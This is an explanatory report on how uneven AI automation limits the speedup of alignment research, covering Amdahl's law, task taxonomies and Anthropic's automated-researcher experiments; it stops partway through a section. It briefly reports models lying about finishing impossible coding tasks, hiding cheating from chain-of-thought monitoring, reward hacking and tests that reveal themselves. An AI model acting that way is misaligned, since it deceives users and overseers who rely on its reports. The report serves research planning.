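# How uneven automation limits the speedup of alignment research

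## What is an Amdahl-style bottleneck, and why does it matter for alignment research?

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. Alignment concerns a system's aims, not its skill or morals. An aligned system could lack the skill to do its task. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, points out that an AI could also run a massive phishing campaign for a ruthless scammer and be perfectly aligned with him. Capabilities research is research on making AI systems more able or cheaper to run, and it gets most of the field's resources. Transformer estimates that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many by 2025.

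Several AI developers intend to have AI systems do a large and growing share of alignment research, an approach usually called automated alignment research. An Amdahl-style bottleneck is one reason to doubt how much this would help. If AI systems make some of the work very fast but leave the rest about as slow as before, the slow part ends up taking nearly all of the time, and the research as a whole speeds up far less than its fast parts do. The name comes from Amdahl's law, a 1967 rule about computers.

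### The plan to automate alignment research

The main worry behind the plan is that if AI systems take over much of capabilities research, models may improve faster than people can work out how to align them. One sign of this pace is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which the research organisation METR measures by how long they take a skilled person. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), that length at first doubled roughly every seven months, and since 2024 has doubled about every three. If the recent trend continued, AI systems could complete projects that would take a skilled person several months by mid-2028.

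Nobody knows whether this would make AI progress as a whole much faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence mixed. It describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated that, if AI systems outperformed human researchers at month-long projects, there would be an 18% chance of six years' worth of AI progress (as much as from 2018 to 2024) happening in two. That is unlikely, but the chance seems high enough to plan for. Another possible response is to slow capabilities development. In June 2026, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research could keep up, according to Scientific American.

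The plan to speed up the alignment side goes back to Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI. In March 2022 he published "A minimal viable product for alignment" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The title uses a business term for the least that a company can usefully release. Leike's version was an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. People would then not have to solve the whole problem themselves, which they might be unable to do. He thought the system need not be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. He also expected people to find it easier to recognise a good alignment idea than to come up with one.

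In 2022, Leike thought a shortage of talent was holding the field back, because researchers had more projects they were excited about than people to carry them out. If he was right, AI systems that carry out projects would relieve that shortage, but Amdahl's law raises the question of what would become scarce next. Leike also warned that day-to-day empirical alignment work looks a lot like ordinary machine-learning work, so a system that speeds up alignment research might speed up capabilities research even more.

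In July 2023, OpenAI made the idea a company goal. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI gave the team four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date. Its stated reason was more about supervision than speed. OpenAI argued that current alignment techniques depend on people supervising AI systems, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are.

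Leike still holds to the plan, although the team no longer exists. He now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic and, Transformer reports, still hopes to build a model that is as good at alignment research as his own team and that the team would trust more than itself to do it well. According to the same article, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI systems improve themselves. Joe Carlsmith, also at Anthropic, discusses Leike's milestone in *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* and defines it as safely automating alignment research at the level of top human experts.

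In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute criticise the plan to automate alignment research, but they call it a leading proposal for aligning superintelligent AI. Under this plan, developers first build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design evaluations, and confirm that these agents are not covertly pursuing aims of their own. The agents then help produce the evidence that each next generation is safe, and take over more of the research as they improve. People hand over primary responsibility once the agents outperform them at *all* relevant alignment tasks. Until then, possibly for a long time, agents do some of the tasks and people do the others, and Amdahl's law applies to work divided in this way.

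### Amdahl's law

Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, disputed the claim by some computer designers that single processors had reached their limits and that large gains would come only from connecting many processors to work on a problem together. About 40% of the instructions executed in production runs were for managing data, which he called housekeeping, and that share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping also seemed to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping but was unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

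A 100-minute job with 40 minutes of housekeeping shows roughly where those numbers come from. Halving the housekeeping leaves 20 minutes, so the job can run at most five times faster, even if everything else takes no time. Cutting the housekeeping to a third leaves about 13 minutes, which raises the limit to seven and a half times. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

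His paper contains no equations. Later authors built the formula, as Végh (2017), in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, notes. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, gives it in its usual form:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-P) + \frac{P}{N}}$$

Here P is the share of the work that gets faster, and N is how many times faster it gets. (In a computer, N is the number of processors.) The denominator is the new total time if the old total time was 1. The unchanged share takes as long as before, and the faster share takes 1/N as long.

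Végh adds that the law holds for any activity that people can partly run in parallel, not only computing, and that P is a share of *time*, which people often confuse with a share of instructions. Counting tasks on a list is the same mistake in research. If AI systems can do nine of the ten tasks in a project, P might be 0.9, but if the tenth task used to take most of the year, P is far lower.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 50 of which are spent coding and running experiments, and AI speeds up only that work. If AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 55 days, a speedup of about 1.8. If AI makes it a hundred times faster, the project takes 50.5 days. Even if the coding and experiments took no time, the other 50 days would remain, so the project would be only twice as fast. This largest possible overall speedup is called the ceiling, and it equals 1/(1−P), where P is the fraction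 of the original time spent on the automated tasks.

| Share of the work that speeds up | That share goes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

After a tenfold speedup of the automated half, the 100-day project takes 55 days, 50 of which are slow work. Raising that speedup to a hundredfold saves another four and a half days, while cutting the slow work by a tenth saves five. Almost any further improvement worth having therefore has to come from the slow work.

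Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed split between the work that speeds up and the work that does not. Lu contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which instead lets the workload grow with the machine. The speedup is then (1−P) + P·N, or 5.5 for the project whose experiments go ten times faster. The two laws are compatible because Amdahl's gives the time needed to finish the same project, while Gustafson's gives the amount of work done in the same time. All of the extra work is of the kind that speeds up. These formulas don't measure whether ten times as many experiments are worth much to alignment researchers who still have limited time to think about them.

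### Jagged capability

Amdahl's law matters here only if AI speeds up some of the work much more than the rest. The usual reason to expect this is that AI capability is jagged, meaning that an AI system is good at some tasks and bad at others that people find similarly hard.

The word comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. Gans (2026) writes in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. According to Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Ethan Mollick, one of the experimenters, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy then spread the term. One of Toner's examples is an AI system that ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees. It sometimes told customers to send payment to an address it had made up, and it sold metal objects at a loss because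 it had not looked up what they cost.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. The method counts how many standard deviations the model's score on each task lies above or below the human average. A model equally far above people at everything would count as smooth. In the paper's example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average for human experts on a mathematics competition, but 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above those averages. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and the paper uses these numbers only to illustrate the method, but they do show that a particular weakness can shrink a good deal from one model to the next.

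The causes are less clear. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies them in a small artificial task, on the grounds that with large systems, researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the system carries them out.

Jaggedness makes it harder for someone running a research project to judge an AI system's competence at one task from its performance on another. A manager who sees a junior colleague write excellent experimental code has some reason to trust her reading of the results, but the same inference is weak for an AI system. Gans stresses that the failures are often local and opaque, so a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively. Somebody has to check its work, and the time spent checking belongs to the slow share, even when the task being checked looks automated.

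### The claim

This report examines the claim that AI systems speed up some alignment research tasks far more than others, and that the time still needed for the tasks they speed up least limits the overall speedup, however fast the other tasks become.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the same argument about AI-assisted work in general. AI agents correspond to the processors, routine subtasks to the parallel work, and the novel part of a task to the serial work, because it has to wait for a person to think. Adding agents does not speed up that thinking. The paper's simulations check only that the model's consequences follow from its assumptions, and the paper acknowledges that they do not prove the model. The argument's strength therefore depends on whether real research divides this way, and on how large each part is.

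How much a slow task limits research depends on how large the task is. People often leave this out and say that "research can go only as fast as its least automated task", which is fine as a summary but wrong if taken literally. A contributor to *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a forum exchange about AI forecasts, similarly describes a process "bottlenecked by its slowest step", and Mollick writes in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that a system "is only as functional as its worst components".

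Suppose that AI makes the slow part of the work M times faster, where M may be as low as 1, meaning no faster at all. If the rest takes no time, then

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{M}{1-P}$$

Now compare two projects. In one, the slow task used to take 5% of the time and AI does not speed it up at all, so the ceiling is 1/0.05, or 20. In the other, the slow task used to take half of the time and AI makes it three times faster, so the ceiling is 3/0.5, or 6. The project with the less automated task has the higher ceiling. On the literal reading it could not have sped up at all. (Real research has more than two parts, but the same reasoning extends to many tasks.)

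In an example from Mollick's One Useful Thing, researchers used an AI system to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are large syntheses of medical studies, in two days. They estimated that this represented about twelve work-years of conventional reviewing. The system could not email study authors to ask for unpublished data, so a human expert still had to handle those cases. Mollick is right that this shows the process resists full automation, but the speedup is still enormous, and in Amdahl's terms it is limited by the number of hours the expert needs.

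The literal version holds for a production line with a fixed crew at each station, where work piles up in front of the slowest. Research teams are usually less rigid. A researcher who no longer has to write code can spend the day working out what the results mean. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a formal economic model of AI research, allows for this shift and derives a "human-bottleneck bound", the most research that a given number of people could produce with unlimited computing power. In the strictest case, where no kind of work can make up for another, the bound is the number of people divided by the share of tasks that only people can do, which is Amdahl's ceiling again. The bound rises as that share shrinks.

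Bowkis and colleagues are mainly worried that automated alignment research could finish on schedule but contain errors that nobody notices. Checking for these errors also limits the speedup, because the more carefully people check, the larger the slow share of the work becomes.

The ceiling on the speedup matters more when there is less time. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, reports that some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to take place in a critical period of six to twelve months. The paper disputes their assumption that alignment research will become more productive as AI systems become more capable. If the ceiling is 2, researchers can do at most two years' worth of work in twelve months, measured at the old pace. For them to do ten years' worth, the tasks that AI does not speed up must originally have taken no more than a tenth of their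 time.

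## What tasks make up alignment research, and which are easiest to automate?

The limit on the speedup depends on which tasks AI systems speed up. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said he expected AI to take over OpenAI's alignment research one type of task at a time, rather than replace researchers one by one, with people spending more and more of their time on the remaining tasks. He wanted AI systems to eventually do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, which he thought could multiply research output by as much as a thousand. Amdahl's formula gives that thousandfold limit only if the 99.9% is a share of time.

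Alignment research divides roughly into five tasks: coding and running experiments, reviewing literature, formulating problems, choosing directions, and interpreting results. Coding and running an experiment that somebody has already specified is the easiest to automate. Formulating problems and choosing directions look hardest. Reviewing literature and interpreting results each include some work that is easy to automate and some that is hard.

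### One project, five tasks

Suppose a team at an AI company has a new training method that rewards a model for admitting when it has failed. The team wants to know whether the method makes the model less deceptive.

Somebody first has to decide that this project is worth doing. The team could instead spend the same three months on a tool that detects lies from a model's internal activity, or on a different risk altogether. The right choice depends on how likely the method is to work and whether it would still work on much more capable models, and nobody knows either at the start.

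The team then has to formulate the problem, which means turning "less deceptive" into a question that an experiment can answer. A deceptive model might state something it has good evidence against, mislead a user with a carefully chosen truth, or behave well only when it thinks someone is watching. Each of these needs a different experiment. Suppose the team narrows the question to how often the model falsely claims to have finished a coding task. Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

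Reviewing the literature could change the plan. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* lists an experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained a model not to express bad intentions in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The training hid the model's cheating but did not remove it. A team that knew this would check whether the new method worked by comparing what the model claimed with what the code did, instead of relying on the model's written reasoning.

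The next step is coding and running the experiment. The team writes a few hundred impossible coding tasks, trains one copy of the model with the new method and one without it, runs both copies on the tasks, and counts the false claims. Suppose the rate of false claims is 30% without the new method and 10% with it.

The team still has to interpret that result. The model may have become more honest in general, or it may have learned to admit failure only on coding tasks. It may have noticed that the tasks were impossible and guessed that this was a test. Or it may now report failure every time, even on tasks it has completed, which would lower the count without making the model more honest. The team can check that last explanation by adding some solvable tasks, but only if someone thinks to do so.

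In practice, these steps don't follow such a neat order. Someone has to decide what counts as a false claim before anyone can write the code, and that decision also limits what the result can mean. If the result is puzzling, the team goes back to its definition or to the literature, and if it is disappointing, the team may end the project.

### What makes a task easy to automate

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) lists five properties that determine how quickly AI takes over a research task: how easily someone can check the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists for that type of work, and how many fields the task combines.

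Most of these factors matter because of how developers train AI systems. If a check is reliable and takes little time or money, a developer can have a model attempt a task many thousands of times and reward the successes. Slow feedback means fewer attempts, and a vague specification makes it unclear which attempts to reward. Existing examples give the model a better starting point, but alignment research has few of them. Carlsmith points out that the field is young and also has few experts who could give feedback.

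Counting false claims does well on all five properties, while deciding whether to do the project at all does badly on them. The code for counting usually runs or crashes within minutes, the internet is full of similar code, and the job takes little besides programming. A team deciding whether to do the project may wait years to find out whether it chose well, and it never sees how the alternatives would have gone. Researchers rarely write down how they made such a choice. The decision also draws on knowledge of machine learning, guesses about future AI systems, and what the company is likely to adopt.

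Some tasks do well on one property and badly on another. One of Africa's examples is Google DeepMind's work on debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems by having them argue against each other in front of a judge. Researchers can specify a debate well enough to train models on it, but the exchanges are long, each turn depends on the ones before, and the reward is infrequent and often wrong. Progress has been slow even though the team is strong and has access to automation. Africa also reports a colleague's view that theoretical computer science will be slower to automate than machine-learning experiments, because the step from a real problem to an abstract one is hard to check, even when the proof that follows is easy to check.

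Still, Africa thinks the properties usually go together, and he sorts research into four categories on that basis:

- Specified technical execution is carrying out something that somebody has already defined, such as running a standard set of evaluations on a new model.
- Open-ended technical work stays within one domain but leaves more to decide. Examples are designing a new test for sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and working out what some part of a model's internal activity represents.
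- Formalization turns a vague worry into a precise question. His example is defining "deceptive alignment", roughly a model's pretending to be aligned, precisely enough that someone could write a test for it and be confident that it tests the right thing.
- Conceptual and strategic judgement covers deciding which directions deserve work, and weighing different kinds of evidence about how far to trust a model.

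He expects automation to arrive in roughly that order. In the false-claims project, writing and running the code is specified execution, choosing the definition is formalization, and deciding to do the project is strategic judgement.

The evidence is much better for the start of this order than for the end. Africa wrote the note to help his own team plan, using benchmark scores and what people at AI companies told him. He has plenty of both for specified execution. He calls the quantitative evidence for formalization "thin" and asks readers to suggest good benchmarks. His evidence for strategic judgement is mostly that nobody claims to have automated it, which may only mean that few people have tried.

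### How people judge the work

Carlsmith divides research only by how people evaluate it. In what he calls number-go-up research, people mainly check whether a clear numerical score improved. His standard example of such a score is how well a model predicts internet text. In alignment research, the score might be how often a model flatters its users or cheats on its tests.

In normal science, people ask looser questions, such as whether an interpretation fits the rest of the data and which experiment to run next. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of answering these. He attributes this to constant contact with experiments and to formal methods such as mathematical proof.

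People have to judge conceptual research without either kind of help. They think and argue about it, but then don't get to see the answer. Philosophy and predictions about the far future are like this, and people have a weaker record in them. Carlsmith puts some alignment research in the same category, including work on identifying threats and on alignment methods that nobody can test yet.

Research is conceptual in this sense if it lacks good checks, however much hard thinking went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could check it with mathematics and observation. A topic can also change category. Much of the early discussion of deceptive alignment was theoretical, but researchers can now test some of its hypotheses because models have become more capable.

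The false-claims project is mostly normal science under these definitions. Adjusting the training method to get the rate of false claims below 10% would be number-go-up research. Deciding what a low rate implies about a far more capable model would be conceptual research, because the team has to decide before it can test such a model.

Bowkis and colleagues make a related distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, following an earlier one by Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

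Fuzziness alone doesn't make a task hard to automate. Identifying objects in a picture is fuzzy, yet people can easily tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down the rule they are using. In Africa's terms, the task is badly specified but easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues give writing as another example, since models already write fairly well and people can give reliable feedback on it.

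They worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which they define as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Averaging over more reviewers would reduce random mistakes, but it doesn't help when reviewers all tend to make the same mistake, and a model that learns from their approval learns that mistake too. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, although evidence for it was lacking. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

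Bowkis and colleagues find three tasks of this kind in alignment research. One is judging what a measurement implies about alignment. Researchers can't safely test a powerful model by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes such as honesty tests and judge how much these show. Another is combining evidence. If an AI system writes ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe, together they look like strong evidence, but all ten may depend on the same assumption about how models work, and if it is false, none of them is reliable. Both tasks are needed for an overall safety assessment, which is a judgement, drawn from all the evidence, of how likely a given AI system is to be misaligned. The third task is steering a body of research, which includes deciding whether people have chosen a wide enough range of directions.

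Carlsmith is more optimistic about interpreting results. He argues that competing interpretations of an experiment often lead to different predictions, which researchers can test. Experiments on AI models also run at computer speed, and researchers can look inside a model far more easily than neuroscientists can look inside a brain. This seems right for the false-claims result, where researchers could quickly identify a model that always reports failure by giving it solvable tasks. It seems less right for the question of how a far more capable model would behave. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence. It remains disputed how much of the interpretation in alignment research is of this harder kind, and neither Carlsmith nor Bowkis and colleagues give an estimate.

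### Where designing a measure belongs

The published divisions differ most in how they treat the design of measures. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once the aim is settled. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by checking its training data or monitoring it during training. Cotton-Barratt describes empirical research as science and direct work as engineering. Applying the team's new method to the company's next model would be direct work, which the list of five tasks mostly leaves out because it covers only research.

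Cotton-Barratt counts the design of metrics and benchmarks as conceptual research, though he admits that researchers currently do it in the middle of their experimental work and that it is often the hardest part. He separates it from running experiments because AI may automate one without the other. Running alignment experiments takes nearly the same abilities as running capabilities experiments, and AI systems seem on track to acquire those abilities anyway. He finds it easy to imagine that they could do all of this and still be unable to design a good metric, because theoretical work gives no verifiable signal of what counts as progress. In the example, an AI system could find the training settings that give the fewest false claims about coding, but counting those claims would not show whether they are a good measure of deception.

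He adds that researchers might get better at reasoning out which kinds of training produce aligned systems than at measuring whether a system is aligned. Training a model to score as well as possible on the best available measure could then give a worse result than training it according to their best guess.

Others divide the work differently. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise includes designing evaluations in the empirical work that AI agents take on first. Africa classes a new test for sycophancy as open-ended technical work, but says a test for deceptive alignment has to wait for formalization. His split seems the most useful one here, because people can recognise sycophancy and so can tell whether a test finds it, but they have no such way to check a test for deceptive alignment.

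A single paper can fall into several categories. In 2023, Burns and colleagues asked whether supervision by a weak model could bring out a stronger model's abilities, and they scored their methods by how much of the performance gap between the two models the training closed. Carlsmith lists the paper as an example of empirical research, and he counts attempts to improve this kind of result as number-go-up research. Inventing the score would be conceptual research by Cotton-Barratt's definition. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to come up with such ideas and scores only at a later stage of automation.

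None of these authors uses the list of five tasks, so the following placements are approximate.

| Task | Carlsmith | Africa | Bowkis and colleagues | Cotton-Barratt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and running experiments | Number-go-up research or normal science | Specified execution | Crisp | Empirical |
| Reviewing literature | Mostly normal science | Strategic judgement, if it means drawing lessons from a whole body of work | Fuzzy, if it means judging what a paper implies | No clear place |
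| Formulating problems | Conceptual, unless an experiment can test the answer | Formalization | Fuzzy, often hard to supervise | Conceptual |
| Choosing directions | Normal science for the next experiment, conceptual for overall strategy | Strategic judgement | Fuzzy and hard to supervise | Conceptual |
| Interpreting results | Normal science for one experiment, conceptual for a safety case | Open-ended technical work for one result, strategic judgement for all the evidence | Fuzzy, and hard to supervise when the question is whether a model is aligned | Empirical, or conceptual if the measure itself is in doubt |

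All of them give the least attention to reviewing literature. Anyone can check a summary of a paper by reading the paper, but it is much harder to check that a review has left out nothing important. For the team in the example, the serious mistake would have been to miss the experiment by Baker and colleagues.

### Judgement calls inside crisp tasks

Coding and running experiments involves many small decisions with no clear right answer, even though the work looks well defined. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour from another model. The system has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to set up, how to interpret what the other model did and how to present the results. The false-claims experiment requires similar decisions. If the model writes "this should now work", somebody has to decide whether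 that counts as claiming to have finished. A strict rule and a lenient one might give quite different rates from the same data.

An AI system may also get something wrong that nobody would have thought to specify. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see it. The name reveals the test to the model, which could ruin the experiment. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer might not look for it.

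Most of these decisions probably matter very little, and a team that checked all of them would lose much of the time it had saved. But the team can't always tell in advance which ones matter. File names usually don't matter. A second AI system could review the work, and if it pointed out the file name, a researcher could confirm the problem in seconds. If the second system found nothing wrong, she would have to trust it or check the work herself.

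Reading transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, is similar. *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post on Leike's blog, reports that Claude now does most of this reading. Classifying each transcript is fairly well defined once there is a rule. But a researcher who reads two hundred of them may also notice odd behaviour she wasn't looking for, which can lead to a better question. If an AI system does the classifying and gives her only the count, she gets the result sooner but misses the odd behaviour, unless the system recognises it as odd and tells her.

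All this makes it hard to say how much of the work AI has sped up. Suppose a researcher logs an eight-hour day as coding, but spends six hours writing and debugging code and two hours deciding what to count and how. If AI takes over the writing and debugging and she still makes the decisions, it has sped up three quarters of the day, and the day's work can get done at most four times as fast.

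## How well do AI systems do each task now?

The evidence is much stronger for some of the five tasks than for others. Anthropic has run two substantial experiments in which AI agents did alignment research that had a numerical score. There is little evidence on how well AI systems formulate problems, and it is indirect. Much of the remaining evidence is about AI research in general, so it applies to alignment research only where the work is similar.

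### Coding and running experiments

The most detailed evidence about alignment research itself comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that look for ways to train a bad behaviour out of a model. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten alignment failures, one at a time. These included sycophancy, deception, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants) and jailbreaks (wording a harmful request to get around a model's safeguards). The agents trained small models, with about two to seven billion parameters.

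Each run started with four agents surveying the literature. Five other agents then worked on the same failure in parallel, repeating a loop:

1. An agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of everything tried so far, searches the web, and ranks a few candidate methods.
2. It writes up its first choice as a short paper, before it has any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects the method if it uses benchmark data or copies the answers of a stronger model.
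4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the result goes on the leaderboard, where the other agents can read the code and build on it.

The loop continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

Every failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

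$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

If the untrained model answers honestly 60% of the time and the trained one 80%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 53%. This encourages the agents to look for methods that improve every benchmark. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

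Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents because a search like this can easily find methods that work only on the benchmarks it optimises. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The team then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held up. They also ran audits with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every audit. The audits are the cleanest of these tests, because the team had used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to test further. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the result did not generalise, so the agents' success depended partly on people putting together a varied set of benchmarks.

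Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. All the researchers had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (two and a half years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method and was paid $150 an hour. They could use AI to find papers and write up the idea, but the idea had to be their own. The team then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the best AI method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents overtook that idea after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

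This was not a like-for-like comparison, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as one. The human researchers submitted a method and could not revise it, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts and saw the score of each. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either failed to score above zero or damaged the model's general abilities. A researcher who saw that result might have fixed the method by training the model a little less aggressively.

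Taking the best of 150 attempts also overstates the agents' performance. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. The results on the hidden benchmark show that the agents' gains were not just luck, but their lead over the human ideas is probably smaller than it looks. The 28 researchers may also not have been the strongest in the field.

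Still, the agents found many workable methods, and using the model cost about $4 an hour. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. The August version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", fits the evidence better.

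In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% in a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was trying to maximise the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent test, and neither score covers failures outside the ten.

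An earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in April 2026, tested AI agents on a problem closer to supervising very capable systems. In this weak-to-strong problem, which Burns and colleagues studied in 2023, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, and the score is the share of the performance gap closed. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

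The agents worked about ten times as many hours as the two people, assuming the people worked ordinary weeks. A more serious limitation is that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic suggests on its alignment blog that automating this kind of research is "already practical". That seems right for raising the score in a small experiment, but nobody can yet use the result to supervise a production model.

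AI systems are also very good at fixed-goal experiments in AI research more broadly. Anthropic asks every new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

AI capability is uneven even within coding and running experiments, the task that is easiest to automate. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported estimates of how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research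 tasks* adds a rate of 43% for building research infrastructure. These rates also depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. If they hand over routine monitoring but unusually difficult code, the gap will look larger than it is.

### Reviewing literature

Chen and colleagues' experiment also provides a little evidence about reviewing alignment literature. When they reran the sycophancy search without the opening survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing the agents' internet access made no detectable difference. One good survey at the start may help more than many quick searches later.

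Each version was run only once, though, and Chen and colleagues call the result only suggestive. In a similar comparison, they removed the forum where the agents share results, and the fraction of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. The starting scores in the two comparisons differ by about six points, so a difference of several points can arise without any change to the survey.

Even if this result were reliable, it would not measure errors and omissions. The score goes up if the survey contains something useful, but it doesn't necessarily go down if the survey describes a paper wrongly or omits important work, such as the experiment by Baker and colleagues in the false-claims example.

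The agents also stayed close to the best-known methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach from a published paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. The narrow focus did no obvious harm here, since searches that explored more widely did not score better. It could do more harm on a problem where the standard methods don't work.

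The twelve Cochrane reviews in Mollick's example suggest that AI can do large reviews very quickly. But medical reviewers follow explicit rules about which studies to include, while an alignment researcher usually has to decide what counts as relevant. In AI research generally, the Russian technology site iXBT reports that OpenAI's agents successfully answered technical questions 72% of the time (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). Some of those questions may require reading papers, but others are probably about the company's own code.

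### Formulating problems

In both Anthropic experiments, people formulated the problem before the agents started. Wen and colleagues chose the weak-to-strong problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Chen and colleagues chose ten widely studied failures and validated each benchmark before using it. They note that a new failure may have no benchmark, perhaps because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, and their agents would then have nothing to optimise. As future work, they suggest developing a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test.

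The closest experimental evidence comes from AI research in general. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) introduces a benchmark for "experimental research taste", meaning how well a model chooses experiments and draws conclusions from them. The model normally receives a fixed problem and can have its work scored as it goes. Four of the eight tasks also have a version that withholds the scoring method, so the model has to work out its own measure of progress.

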